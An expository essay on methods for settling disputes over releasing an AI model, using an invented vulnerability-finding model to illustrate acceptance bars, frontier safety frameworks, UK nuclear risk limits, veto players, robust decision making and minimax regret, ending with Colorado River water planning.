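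Questioning every party this closely would be slow, so Choo and colleagues do it only when necessary. The organiser proposes a mix and asks each party in turn until one refuses, then works out that party's boundary, proposes a new mix that respects every boundary found so far, and asks again. The process ends when everyone accepts or when no mix fits the known boundaries. In the worked table, if the organiser starts by proposing vetted release, the developer and the regulator accept but the clinics refuse. After finding the clinics' boundary, the organiser proposes vetted release in about 86% of sectors, and everyone accepts, so the organiser never has to find the developer's boundary.

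The algorithm stops at the first acceptable mix, even if a better one exists. It builds each new proposal by taking as much as possible of the first option on the list, then as much as possible of the second. If the organiser lists full release first in the worked table, the result is full release in 28% of sectors, vetted release in 17% and withholding in 55%. All three parties accept this mix too, but the developer's loss is 57 and the regulator's is 45, compared with 47 and 23 under the other mix. The clinics' loss is 40 under both. Whoever writes the list can therefore steer the result, much as a chair can by setting the order of votes. A sensible organiser would treat the first acceptable mix as a starting point and look for improvements.

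The number of questions depends on how many stakeholders turn out to be obstacles. With 100 stakeholders, three options and whole-number scores, full questioning takes up to about 3,100 questions, while the step-by-step method takes at most about 230 if there is only one obstacle. In the worst case, where each round finds a new objector last, the step-by-step method takes more questions than full questioning because the organiser keeps going back to everyone else. For n stakeholders and m options, this worst case grows in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε), where ε is the precision of the scores. A second, randomised method questions small samples of stakeholders closely and gives more weight to those who object. When there are far more stakeholders than options, it needs to find the boundaries of only a small fraction of them on average. Choo and colleagues also prove that every method needs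 a number of questions at least proportional to the number of stakeholders, because anyone left out might be the one who would refuse.

If the organiser can predict who is likely to object and asks them first, the process takes fewer rounds. The worst-case guarantee holds even if the prediction is wrong.

If no mix of m options works, there is always a group of at most m stakeholders whose bars alone rule out every mix. With the clinics' bar at 30, that group is the developer and the clinics, so no change in the regulator's position would help, and more meetings about the same three options would be wasted. Choo and colleagues recommend changing the list of options, for example by adding safeguards. The developer might keep each flaw secret until clinics have installed the repair. If that version gave the developer a loss of 50, the regulator 25 and the clinics 28, it would pass without being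 mixed with other options. Paying the clinics to accept is another possibility, though that is a form of bargaining. A party may also relax its bar when it learns that it is one point away from a deal.

### Averages, honesty and lotteries over harm

The method assumes that each party judges a mix by its average loss. This assumption is easiest to defend when the mix plays out many times. Choo and colleagues give the example of a company that sends 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback. Over millions of requests, each party's loss is close to the average. The assumption is harder to defend when the mix is a share of sectors that get the model. Banks and clinics may run some of the same software, so a repair published for a bank can show attackers a way into a clinic, even if the developer withholds the model from the health sector. The clinics' loss might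 then rise steeply as the first few sectors get the model and level off later, and the straight line from 10 to 45 would understate it.

A single draw is harder still. Suppose an official uses a random number to choose vetted release with a probability of 70% and withholding otherwise. The clinics approve before the draw because their expected loss is 34.5, but afterwards they will probably face a loss of 45, which they have already said is too much. Some people will accept a fair lottery over harm and its result. Others think a harm that would be unacceptable if it were certain is no more acceptable when a lottery selects it, and the rights-based parties described earlier are likely to be among them. Such a party judges only the options themselves, so the mix does not remove its objection.

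The other large assumption is that stakeholders answer honestly, and Choo and colleagues deliberately set aside the possibility that they won't. With the original bars, the clinics could answer as though their bar were 31. The only share left would then be 60%, and their loss would be 31 when it might have been 40. The developer has a similar incentive, since answering as though its bar were 48 gets it at least 84%. If both do this, the organiser will correctly conclude from their answers that no acceptable mix exists, although a wide range would have suited them. Exaggerating is risky because neither knows the other's bar, but a party content with the default outcome has little to lose.

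Even honest people may answer differently on different days. Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to future work.

### Gates in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies have described their approval gates most fully in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will judge and limit catastrophic risks from their most capable models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish these frameworks. Most use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards. For example, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed one if it had put the stronger safeguards in place and tested the model again to confirm that it needed no further safeguards.

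A capability threshold differs from an acceptance bar because it measures risk only indirectly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that companies use capability as a stand-in for risk, which safety engineers normally express as the likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold shows that harm is possible, but it often leaves out circumstances that affect how likely or severe the harm is. In the invented example, a test of how many flaws the model finds would not measure how late the clinics install their repairs, which is why they are at risk.

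*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The nearest thing in these frameworks to an acceptance bar is risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on the criteria for it.

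Most companies describe outcomes that they want to prevent. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk. xAI sets a threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No company combines severity with probability, so a reader cannot tell whether a 1% or a 10% chance of a hundred deaths would stop a release. Almost all of the companies also scored 0% on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to tolerate. The developer sets the single standard for passing these gates, while the clinics have no such standard.

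Companies often leave it unclear what happens when a model fails. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when companies use a rival's model as the baseline, each can truthfully report that it has added little risk while the total keeps rising.

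The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a thin document does badly. They also depend on the raters' priorities. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. SaferAI, the organisation Stelling and colleagues belong to, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But anyone can check the finding about probabilities by reading the documents.

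Companies can also rewrite their gates. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced it with version 3.0, which the company calls a "voluntary framework", and by July it had reached version 3.4. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also lists an appendix of notes on the safety levels that governed deployment under version 2.2, and another on commitments related to competitors. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework but leaves the developer to decide what to commit to, and Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a violation.

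### Numerical limits in UK nuclear regulation

British nuclear regulators put numbers on the risks they will tolerate. Nobody may install or operate a nuclear plant without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the operator has to produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the plant is safe. ONR's inspectors judge safety cases with the help of a book of principles, and in July 2026 the regulator published a draft of a new edition. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) gives these limits for the chance of death or of a large accident in any one year:

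| | Unacceptable above | Inspectors stop asking for improvements below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public, from all sources of risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a worker, from all sources of risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident at the site that kills 100 or more people through radiation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Between the two limits the risk is tolerable, but the law still requires the operator to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The last row is comparable to xAI's threshold because both use about a hundred deaths. If an operator reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year, everyone can see that it is over the limit by a factor of a hundred. Nobody can do the same calculation with xAI's figure.

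Even so, the upper limit is not an automatic gate. The legal gate is the licence. ONR states that the risk framework has no legal status and that inspectors should use it to decide where to direct their attention. An existing plant that exceeds the limit may keep running if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term. Inspectors should then seek a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise the regulator is supposed to consider shutting the plant down.

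People in Britain also disagree about who should set the numbers. In the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a government taskforce criticised an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and argued that the government, not individual regulators, should define tolerable risk. In a statement published by UK Parliament in March 2026, the government promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the risk framework. ONR (2026) proposed in a consultation paper to rename its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators" and to raise some of the levels below which inspectors stop asking for more. For radiation reaching a person outside the site in normal operation, that level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. The regulator intends to publish the final text by the end of 2026 and to update the risk framework again after the panel reports.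 Operators who think the numbers are too strict and neighbours who think they are too loose can thus see exactly what to argue about.

AI developers can fairly object to the comparison. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but Ziosi and colleagues accept that no relevant record exists for some AI risks, such as losing control of a system. Harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a probability at all, and a precise-looking score can hide how little anybody knows. These are good reasons not to pretend to measure a 1 in 100,000 risk, but they are weaker reasons not to state a tolerance, because a company can say how much risk it would accept before it knows how much it is taking. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance makes it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards.

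### More vetoes, less change

Political scientists study the same kind of rule in governments. George Tsebelis developed the theory of veto players in the 1990s and set it out in his book *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Parliaments, presidents and the parties in a coalition can all be veto players. Tsebelis looks at the set of alternatives that every veto player would accept in place of the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. The set also tends to shrink as the veto players' views diverge.

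Both effects appear in the worked table. If only the developer and the regulator had vetoes, with bars of 60 and 45, any share of vetted release from 60% to 100% would pass. Giving the clinics a veto cuts the top of the range to 86%. If the clinics move further from the developer by lowering their bar to 35, the top falls to 71%, and at 30 no share passes. If an insurer would accept every mix that the clinics accept, giving it a veto removes nothing, and Tsebelis says that the existing players have absorbed it. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a decision will be, because one hostile party with a veto can block more options than ten friendly ones.

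Tsebelis's veto players compare a proposal with the status quo, whereas an acceptance bar can be set anywhere. The two standards coincide when people judge acceptability against a system already in use, as Choo and colleagues note they often do. If withholding is the default and every party refuses to do worse than the default, the clinics' bar is 10 and the gridlock described earlier follows. A bar of 40 is already a considerable concession. The clinics might make it because the law obliges them to accept a tolerable risk, or because they expect to lose their veto if they always use it. A company or regulator that designs a gate should ask why any party would set its bar above what it gets by refusing.

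There is some evidence that the theory describes real governments. In a 1999 study of laws on working time and working conditions in western Europe from 1981 to 1991, Tsebelis found that coalitions whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. Releasing a product is different from passing a law, but the same reasoning applies because the status quo continues unless everyone agrees to change it.

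A veto favors caution only when the default is cautious, as the worked table showed under both defaults. For instance, the consensus rule at the UN talks on autonomous weapons protects states that want no new limits. People who want AI companies to move more slowly should therefore check what a veto would block before asking for one.

Britain's nuclear plans show how hard it can be to reduce vetoes once they exist. Some projects need several regulators to agree. The government plans to give each of these projects a single point of contact, usually the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and to create a commission to settle questions that cut across the regulators' responsibilities. A coordinator can save an operator months of repeating itself, but as long as each regulator can still refuse, the same designs can pass as before.

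## Finding an option that holds up under every side's view

### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

People can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. In the mid-1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species, which people can support because they think humans have duties to other species, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have to decide cases alongside colleagues with quite different philosophies and can't settle those differences first.

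An agreement of this kind can still be a mistake, as in Mongin's spurious unanimity. The developer and the clinics both wanted the binding laboratory test of the flaw-finder only because they forecast opposite results. One can check this by calculating how each would fare if the other's forecast were right. The clinics' expected loss from the test would rise from 18.5 to 86.5, and the developer's from 13.5 to 81.5. With vetted release, their losses are 45 and 40 whichever forecast is right.

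Vetted release is a robust option here, meaning one that does tolerably well under many forecasts or many parties' loss functions, though it may be best under none. Both parties preferred the test, so the robust option can differ from the one every party prefers. An agreement on the robust option is more likely to last once the facts are known, because neither party needs the other to be wrong.

### Robust decision making, step by step

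Around 2000, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed robust decision making, a method for finding such options. They designed it for deep uncertainty, which *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert 2021) defines as a situation in which the parties don't know, or don't agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how actions lead to consequences. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) also includes disagreement about the value of the outcomes. The difference matters for deployment disputes because a method that can handle disagreement about forecasts may not work when people disagree about values.

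In conventional analysis, analysts forecast the future, identify the best decision for that forecast, and check how much the answer changes if the forecast is slightly off. Parties who reject the forecast never get as far as discussing the options, and anyone who dislikes a policy can attack the forecast behind it. Lempert (2015), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, adds that combining everything people care about into one best-estimate figure can clash with their differing values. Robust decision making reverses the order by having the parties start with proposed decisions and use a computer to find the conditions under which each would fail.

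Analysts begin by working with the people involved to list the goals, options and uncertain factors, and then build a model that links them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) uses as its example a climate policy study in which Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should rely on a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology or both. Their model simulated many energy users with different preferences, who could spread a new technology by learning about it from one another.

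Next they run every option through many futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors, such as the damage from warming or the speed at which a technology gets cheaper. The model had 30 such factors, too many to try every combination, so a search program picked 1,611 varied futures that fitted the historical record. Mid-century emissions varied by up to a factor of ten across these futures. In each future the researchers recorded how far each policy fell short of the best one.

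The analysts then use a program to look for one or two simple rules that describe the conditions under which most of an option's failures occur. For the invented flaw-finder, such a rule might be that vetted release fails the clinics when they take more than two months to install a repair and attackers need less than one month to exploit the flaw. The rules are approximate. Helgeson describes a simplified water-planning exercise in which two rules using only three of 16 uncertain factors captured 75% of the failures, but nearly 40% of the runs that fitted the rules were successes.

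Once the parties know when each option fails, they compare trade-offs. Robalino and Lempert plotted their policies against two probabilities: that climate damage will be severe, and that people will learn from early adopters or costs will fall as use spreads. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. Two people who disagree about the exact numbers can therefore agree on a policy if their estimates fall in the part of the plot where that policy is better. Similarly, people in the earlier hospital example could give accuracy different weights and still support the same diagnostic system.

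Finally the parties revise the options and go round again. Many revised options are adaptive, which means that the parties act now, watch an agreed indicator and change course if it reaches an agreed level. The developer might release the flaw-finder to vetted customers, count break-ins at clinics, and publish repairs more slowly if the count rises. Lempert and his colleagues say that the method does not determine the best strategy and leaves a small number of trade-offs for people to consider. (Planners have since used it on water supplies, coasts and transport.)

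### Minimax regret

Many analysts compare options by regret, which they work out separately for each future. Write L(i, j) for the loss from option i in future j. The regret is

r(i, j) = L(i, j) − the smallest loss that any option gives in future j.

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret across the futures is smallest. It requires no probabilities.

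A recent example is *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), which combines published components into 100 models of the climate and the economy, finds the best path of emissions cuts for each, and tests every path in every model. The path with the smallest maximum regret ends net emissions by 2050. The path that is best on average, if all 100 models are equally likely, takes nearly thirty years longer to do so. Minimizing regret favours faster cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times the average regret of emitting that much too little. The largest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, so the result depends heavily on the most pessimistic models in the set. This is a fair objection to any minimax rule, but choosing by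 average regret gave almost the same path up to 2050.

The same rule works for people if each row of the worked table stands for a view instead of a future. The lowest cost is 5 in the developer's row, 20 in the regulator's and 10 in the clinics', which gives the following regrets.

| View | Withhold | Release to vetted customers | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 85 | 35 | 0 |
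| Security regulator | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Clinics and town councils | 0 | 35 | 85 |
| Largest regret | 85 | **35** | 85 |

Vetted release wins comfortably, but the result still depends on the choice of unit. If the clinics multiply their row by 3, their regrets become 0, 105 and 255. The largest regrets are then 85 for withholding, 105 for vetted release and 255 for full release, so withholding wins. This happens at any multiplier above about 2.4. If the developer instead multiplies its own row by more than about 2.4, full release wins.

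If each party's regrets are divided by its largest regret, vetted release has a scaled regret of 0.41 for the developer, 0 for the regulator and 0.41 for the clinics, whatever units they used for their original scores. This method assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally to every party. A party that scored the three options 10, 11 and 12 would therefore have as much influence as one facing bankruptcy.

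### Options that nobody chooses

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose attackers might adopt a model either slowly or quickly. Option A is a broad release, B is a narrow one, and C is a release with no safeguards.

| Option | Loss if attackers are slow | Loss if attackers are fast | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret with C added |
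|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 50 | **50** |
| B | 55 | 10 | **45** | 55 |
| C | 0 | 100 | not listed | 90 |

With only A and B on the list, A's largest regret is 50, when attackers are fast, and B's is 45, when they are slow, so B wins. Adding option C, which has the best result when attackers are slow, raises B's regret in that future from 45 to 55, while A's largest regret stays at 50. A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed and C has by far the largest regret.

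The worked table has the same weakness. Under delayed publication, the developer keeps each flaw secret until clinics have installed the repair, and the losses are 50 for the developer, 25 for the regulator and 28 for the clinics. This option met every party's acceptance bar, but its largest regret is 45 because the developer would lose only 5 under full release. Vetted release therefore wins, with a largest regret of 35. If a court forbids full release, which was not going to win anyway, the developer's lowest remaining loss is 40. The largest regrets become 50 for withholding, 35 for vetted release and 18 for delayed publication, so delayed publication wins.

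Economists call this menu dependence, and it is closely related to the failure of independence in Arrow's theorem. It lets whoever writes the list of options influence the result. A developer that wants a broad release has a reason to add a reckless release to the list, and its opponents have a reason to remove that option before anyone calculates regrets. It is sensible to run the calculation with and without each losing option, and to treat the choice as undecided if the result changes.

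Lempert and two RAND colleagues, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, defend regret as suited to decision makers who want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". Officials do face criticism that depends on what else they could have done. Mogensen and Thorstad accept the point but give it much less weight than the need for a result that doesn't depend on the options that weren't chosen. They add that an outcome can be a catastrophe even when no better one was possible. If an unstoppable change were about to make the planet uninhabitable, for example, every option would have zero regret.

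### Three worldviews and a lake

Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, extended robust decision making from competing forecasts to competing worldviews. Their example is a hypothetical town on the shore of a clean lake. New development would benefit some current and future residents but could pollute the lake and harm others. Nobody knows how much pollution the lake can take before it tips into a bad state, how polluting the development will be, or how well the town's policies will work.

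The residents' three worldviews come from the cultural theory of risk, a school of social science that TheScienceBreaker's *How people think about risks politics and sustainable development* summarises. Egalitarians value social equity and see nature as fragile. Hierarchists value order and government, and think nature tolerates a good deal as long as someone regulates it. Individualists value competition and free markets, and in this theory they expect nature to recover from whatever people do. The theory also has a fourth type, fatalists, whom the lake study leaves out. In the model, a worldview therefore determines a resident's beliefs about the lake, the goals that matter to them, and the kind of rule they find reasonable.

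Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, who rebuilt the model, set out the town's choices. It can regulate pollution and pay for job training. Hierarchists and individualists use an adaptive rule:

regulation = b × (current pollution − target) + c × (warning that the tipping point is near).

Egalitarians set regulation at one fixed level. Another number, q, sets how much job training the town provides for a given rate of unemployment. The possible goals include a healthy lake, a low peak in pollution, high total output, low unemployment in the old and new industries, and small gaps between the two.

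Lempert and Turner solved the problem separately for each worldview. A strategy was a choice of b, c, q and the target (or of the fixed level). They used a search program to look for strategies that no other strategy could beat on one goal without doing worse on another. This produced a set of good strategies for each worldview, without using weights to rank them.

They then tested each worldview's strategies against the beliefs and goals of the others. To measure regret, they plotted a strategy's results on all of the goals and took the straight-line distance to the nearest point in the other worldview's best set. They put these regrets in a "utopia–dystopia matrix", with a row for each worldview's strategy and a column for each worldview that might describe the real town. The diagonal cells show what happens when people get the strategy they wanted in the world they expected. The other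 cells show, for example, what happens if the town follows the individualists and the lake proves as fragile as the egalitarians feared. The table of regrets for the flaw-finder is a small matrix of the same kind, except that only the values change between columns, while the forecast stays the same. A familiar problem with these distances is that somebody has to decide how much pollution, employment or output counts as one unit before combining them.

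The matrix is meant to help people revise their options. Lempert and Turner devised a rule they thought egalitarians would accept more readily. It keeps regulation constant until development becomes clean enough to pass a threshold. They then searched for versions of the rule that did well under several worldviews. Each group could support such a strategy based on its own beliefs, without conceding anything about the lake. This is close to what Sunstein had in mind.

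No actual egalitarians took part, though, so the study shows that a computer can find candidate compromises, but not that people would accept them. Schönwandt and colleagues also got clearly different strategies when they fed the same parameters into their version, including a single strategy for the egalitarians where Lempert and Turner had found a range. They used different software, did not know the starting point of the original random draws, and stopped each search at 10,000 iterations to save computing time, although their tests suggested that all the searches would settle only at around 80,000. Townspeople who saw one strategy labelled as the egalitarian answer would have had no way of knowing how fragile that result was.

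Schönwandt and colleagues also replaced the three worldviews with 49 profiles, built from how strongly a person values wealth, novelty, following rules and protecting nature. Profiles that differed only slightly could lead to quite different strategies, which is a reason to doubt that three types can represent a town. The researchers did not look for a strategy that would hold up across all 49 profiles.

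### Searching without weights

The search program in the lake study is a many-objective search method. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) applied such a method to an earlier version of the lake problem. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a batch of random strategies, discards those that others beat on every objective, recombines and alters the survivors, and repeats this thousands of times. The remaining strategies approximate the full set of trade-offs, including strategies that no stakeholder had thought of.

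In multi-criteria scoring, people agree on weights before they know what they will have to give up as a result. Singh and colleagues instead show people the trade-offs first, then ask for the minimum result they would accept on each goal. They then test the strategies that meet those minimums under less favourable assumptions. If none passes, the participants can lower their minimums or change the goals and options. In their lake problem, the strategy that maximised expected utility on the standard assumptions did much worse on every goal once those assumptions varied.

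Many-objective search widens a choice more than it narrows it. It removes only the kind of option that de Fine Licht's first step would remove, and such options become rarer with every goal or party the analysts add. With 49 profiles, almost any option could remain, and somebody would still have to choose among those left.

### Objections to robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, the decision rule that the RAND researchers tend to recommend. The rule favours the option that gives a satisfactory result, though perhaps not the best one, in the widest range of futures or under the widest range of probability estimates.

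Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy with voting to argue for choosing the option that is good enough on the most probability estimates. They treat each estimate as a voter. Suppose 60% of these voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each votes for its favourite, the combined policy wins. But if that policy is split into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each version may get only 30%, and the tax wins with 40% although nothing important has changed. If voters instead approve every option that is good enough, both versions keep their 60% and the tax loses. This works only if "good enough" is a fixed level. RAND usually tests for small regret, which depends on what other options are available, so Mogensen and Thorstad reject that test. They also note that the RAND literature doesn't specify how small the regret must be.

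Robust satisficing accepts any satisfactory policy, so it might allow one even when another is better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that it can be one requirement among several, with another to rule out such choices.

A harder objection to answer is that counting the futures in which an option succeeds brings in hidden probabilities. Suppose an option meets its goal in 800 of 1,000 simulated futures. If the analysts add 500 futures in which it fails, its success rate drops from 80% to 53%, though nothing in the world has changed. The count gives every future equal weight, and those weights look much like the probabilities that the method was supposed to avoid. One defence is that a set of probability estimates need not contain a true one, so a count of estimates is not itself a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure that this will persuade people, and it seems to fail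 for futures, since exactly one future will happen. A better response is to skip the count and show the parties where each option fails, as Robalino and Lempert did with their plot. This works as long as people make the final choice themselves.

Helgeson thinks that decision theorists misread these methods when they look for a rule of choice in them, because the methods mainly help structure a decision by identifying which futures matter and which options to consider. That structure is not neutral either, since the analysis usually starts from one proposed policy and looks for the conditions under which it fails. If the analysts start from vetted release, they'll learn a lot about slow repairs at clinics and perhaps nothing about how withholding the model affects hidden flaws. Helgeson reports one reply, that analysts can repeat the exercise with each option as the starting point. That seems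 an easy precaution, and a regulator could reasonably insist on it.

Paul Stern objects to the lake study in particular. In *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, Stern (2021) argues that analysts should ask people what concerns them and then build a model to address those concerns, rather than start from three types taken from social theory. He also thinks the complexity these types add makes the analysis harder to follow and to trust. His point is strong where the parties are few and easy to ask, as with twenty clinics, because analysts can learn what they fear without a theory of culture.

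Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, is more favourable. In her experience, people may change their minds during a deliberation, but they usually change back when they return to their organisations and allies. A compromise that lets each group keep its outlook should therefore last longer than a consensus. Her own practice partly accommodates Stern's view. In a landslide dispute in Italy, she and her colleagues first interviewed people and then sorted their accounts into three narratives. She shares his concern that sophisticated tools may keep ordinary participants out.

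### From uncertain facts to rival values

RAND defines a robust strategy as one with small regret across many futures and different measures of value. Mogensen and Thorstad leave out the different measures of value for simplicity. Most arguments for robustness concern facts, and only some of them carry over to values.

The clearest difference between futures and parties is that only one future will happen, while all the parties will live with the decision. If a release goes badly in 5% of roughly equally likely futures, everyone runs a small risk, but if it goes badly for 5% of the parties, those parties certainly lose. It would be misleading to call an option that satisfies nineteen towns out of twenty 95% robust, and people should defend it as they would any other majority decision.

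Measurement also differs, because the clinics can compare their losses in different futures on their own scale, but no scale covers both the clinics and the developer. That is why tripling one row changed the answer. Value disagreements can have this problem even when everyone measures losses in money. The usual example is the discount rate in climate policy, which sets how much future losses count today and is partly a moral choice. Rennels and colleagues varied it only as a side check, but they cite a 2022 study in which DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad treated it as one more uncertainty in a regret analysis and favoured 2%. Yet $100 of damage in fifty years counts as about $61 today at a rate of 1% and about $23 at 3%. People who care more about the future will therefore tend to record larger regrets, and minimax regret will tend to favour them. Some would welcome that, but the arithmetic doesn't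 justify it.

Adaptive strategies respond to evidence, such as a count of break-ins, so they help with disagreements about facts but not about values. Worldviews mix the two. For example, an egalitarian both expects the lake to be fragile and minds more if it is spoiled. Lempert observes that disagreements over values often turn into disagreements over facts. It helps to separate them where possible by asking each group to score the same outcome and forecast it in separate steps.

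Robustness carries over to values when each party judges an option on its own scale, against the largest loss it will accept. The parties can let an option fail in some futures but still require it to pass for everyone, for example by asking that each party's loss stay within its limit in at least 90% of the simulated futures. Suppose delayed publication gives the clinics a loss of 28 when they install repairs within two months and 60 when they don't, and their limit is 40. If they are late in a quarter of the futures, the option passes for them in only 75% and needs another revision, such as paid help with installation. Somebody has to choose the 90% threshold and the futures to simulate, and if the parties' limits are too far apart, no option will pass, as can also happen with an approval gate.

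## Robustness analysis in river and coastal disputes

### More claims than water

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. Its flow is shrinking, nobody knows how far it will fall, and the states disagree about whose supply to cut. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, spent years applying robustness analysis to the problem, which makes the case a test of the method with both competing forecasts and competing interests.

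Under the Colorado River Compact of 1922, the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) may each use 7.5 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic metres. A 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million, for a total of 16.5 million. The river's natural flow at Lees Ferry in Arizona, near the boundary between the basins, averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024 and 12.4 million from 2000, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026).

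The compact also forbids the Upper Basin states from causing the flow at the boundary to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. The Lower Basin states read this as a duty to deliver the water. The Upper Basin states reply that drought is depleting the river, so they are not causing the decline. This dispute is about the baseline for harm, as is the flaw-finder developer's argument that the break-ins would have happened anyway.

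For two decades, managers covered the gap between supply and demand by drawing down two reservoirs, Lake Powell above the boundary and Lake Mead below it. Rules adopted in 2007 and a 2019 drought plan tied cuts in water use to reservoir levels, but both expired in 2026.

### From the 2012 study to 1,200 futures

RAND researchers introduced robust decision making to the Bureau during its 2012 study of the basin's water supply and demand. They reported in 2013 that the Upper Basin would probably miss the 75 million acre-feet target if the river's long-term average flow fell below 13.8 million acre-feet a year and some eight-year period averaged less than 11.2 million.

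The Bureau then used the method in its review of the rules for after 2026. The summary of its draft review, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), admits that earlier probabilistic projections had not conveyed the real risks and had contributed to poor protection against the drought. The Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that it instead combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels and simulated every option in the resulting 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060 (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty).

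The Bureau drew the 400 sequences from five sources. It took 36 from flows recorded since 1988, 64 from climate models, and 100 from a set that combines a long-term drying trend with greater swings between wet and dry years. Another 50 came from rearranging the years of a severe sixteenth-century drought, and 150 from combining climate projections with the order of wet and dry years in reconstructions of the distant past. For these last 200, a program repeatedly picked the sequence that differed most from those already chosen, to fill gaps. About half of the 400 are drier on average than the years since 1988, and about a tenth average less than 11 million acre-feet a year.

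Each performance measure specified a quantity, a threshold, which side of the threshold the quantity should stay on, and how often. For example, the surface of Lake Powell should stay above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, the dam can no longer generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that engineers do not trust for long use. The Bureau's staff and outside experts chose the measures over three to six meetings per subject, and ran more than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects, including fish, air quality and hydropower.

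The next table gives the main results for the options in the draft. The figures for the largest cuts come from the *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) by the Department of the Interior, the Bureau's parent agency. These figures include assumptions about Mexico's share.

| Option | Largest yearly cut, Lower Basin and Mexico (million acre-feet) | Futures in which Lake Powell always stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Lake Mead always stays above 975 feet | Lake Powell probably drops below 3,500 feet by 2046 if flow averages this or less (million acre-feet a year) |
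|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 20% | 25% | 18.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 25% | 58% | 13.1 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 24% | 71% or 80%, depending on how users share the cuts | 13.9 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 82% | 75% | 9.7 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% | 79% | 9.0 |

The last column is the most useful, because it does not depend on how many dry futures the analysts included. The river averaged 12.7 million acre-feet a year over the 20 years to 2025. If the next 20 years are similar, Lake Powell will probably drop below 3,500 feet under the first three options and stay above it under the other two.

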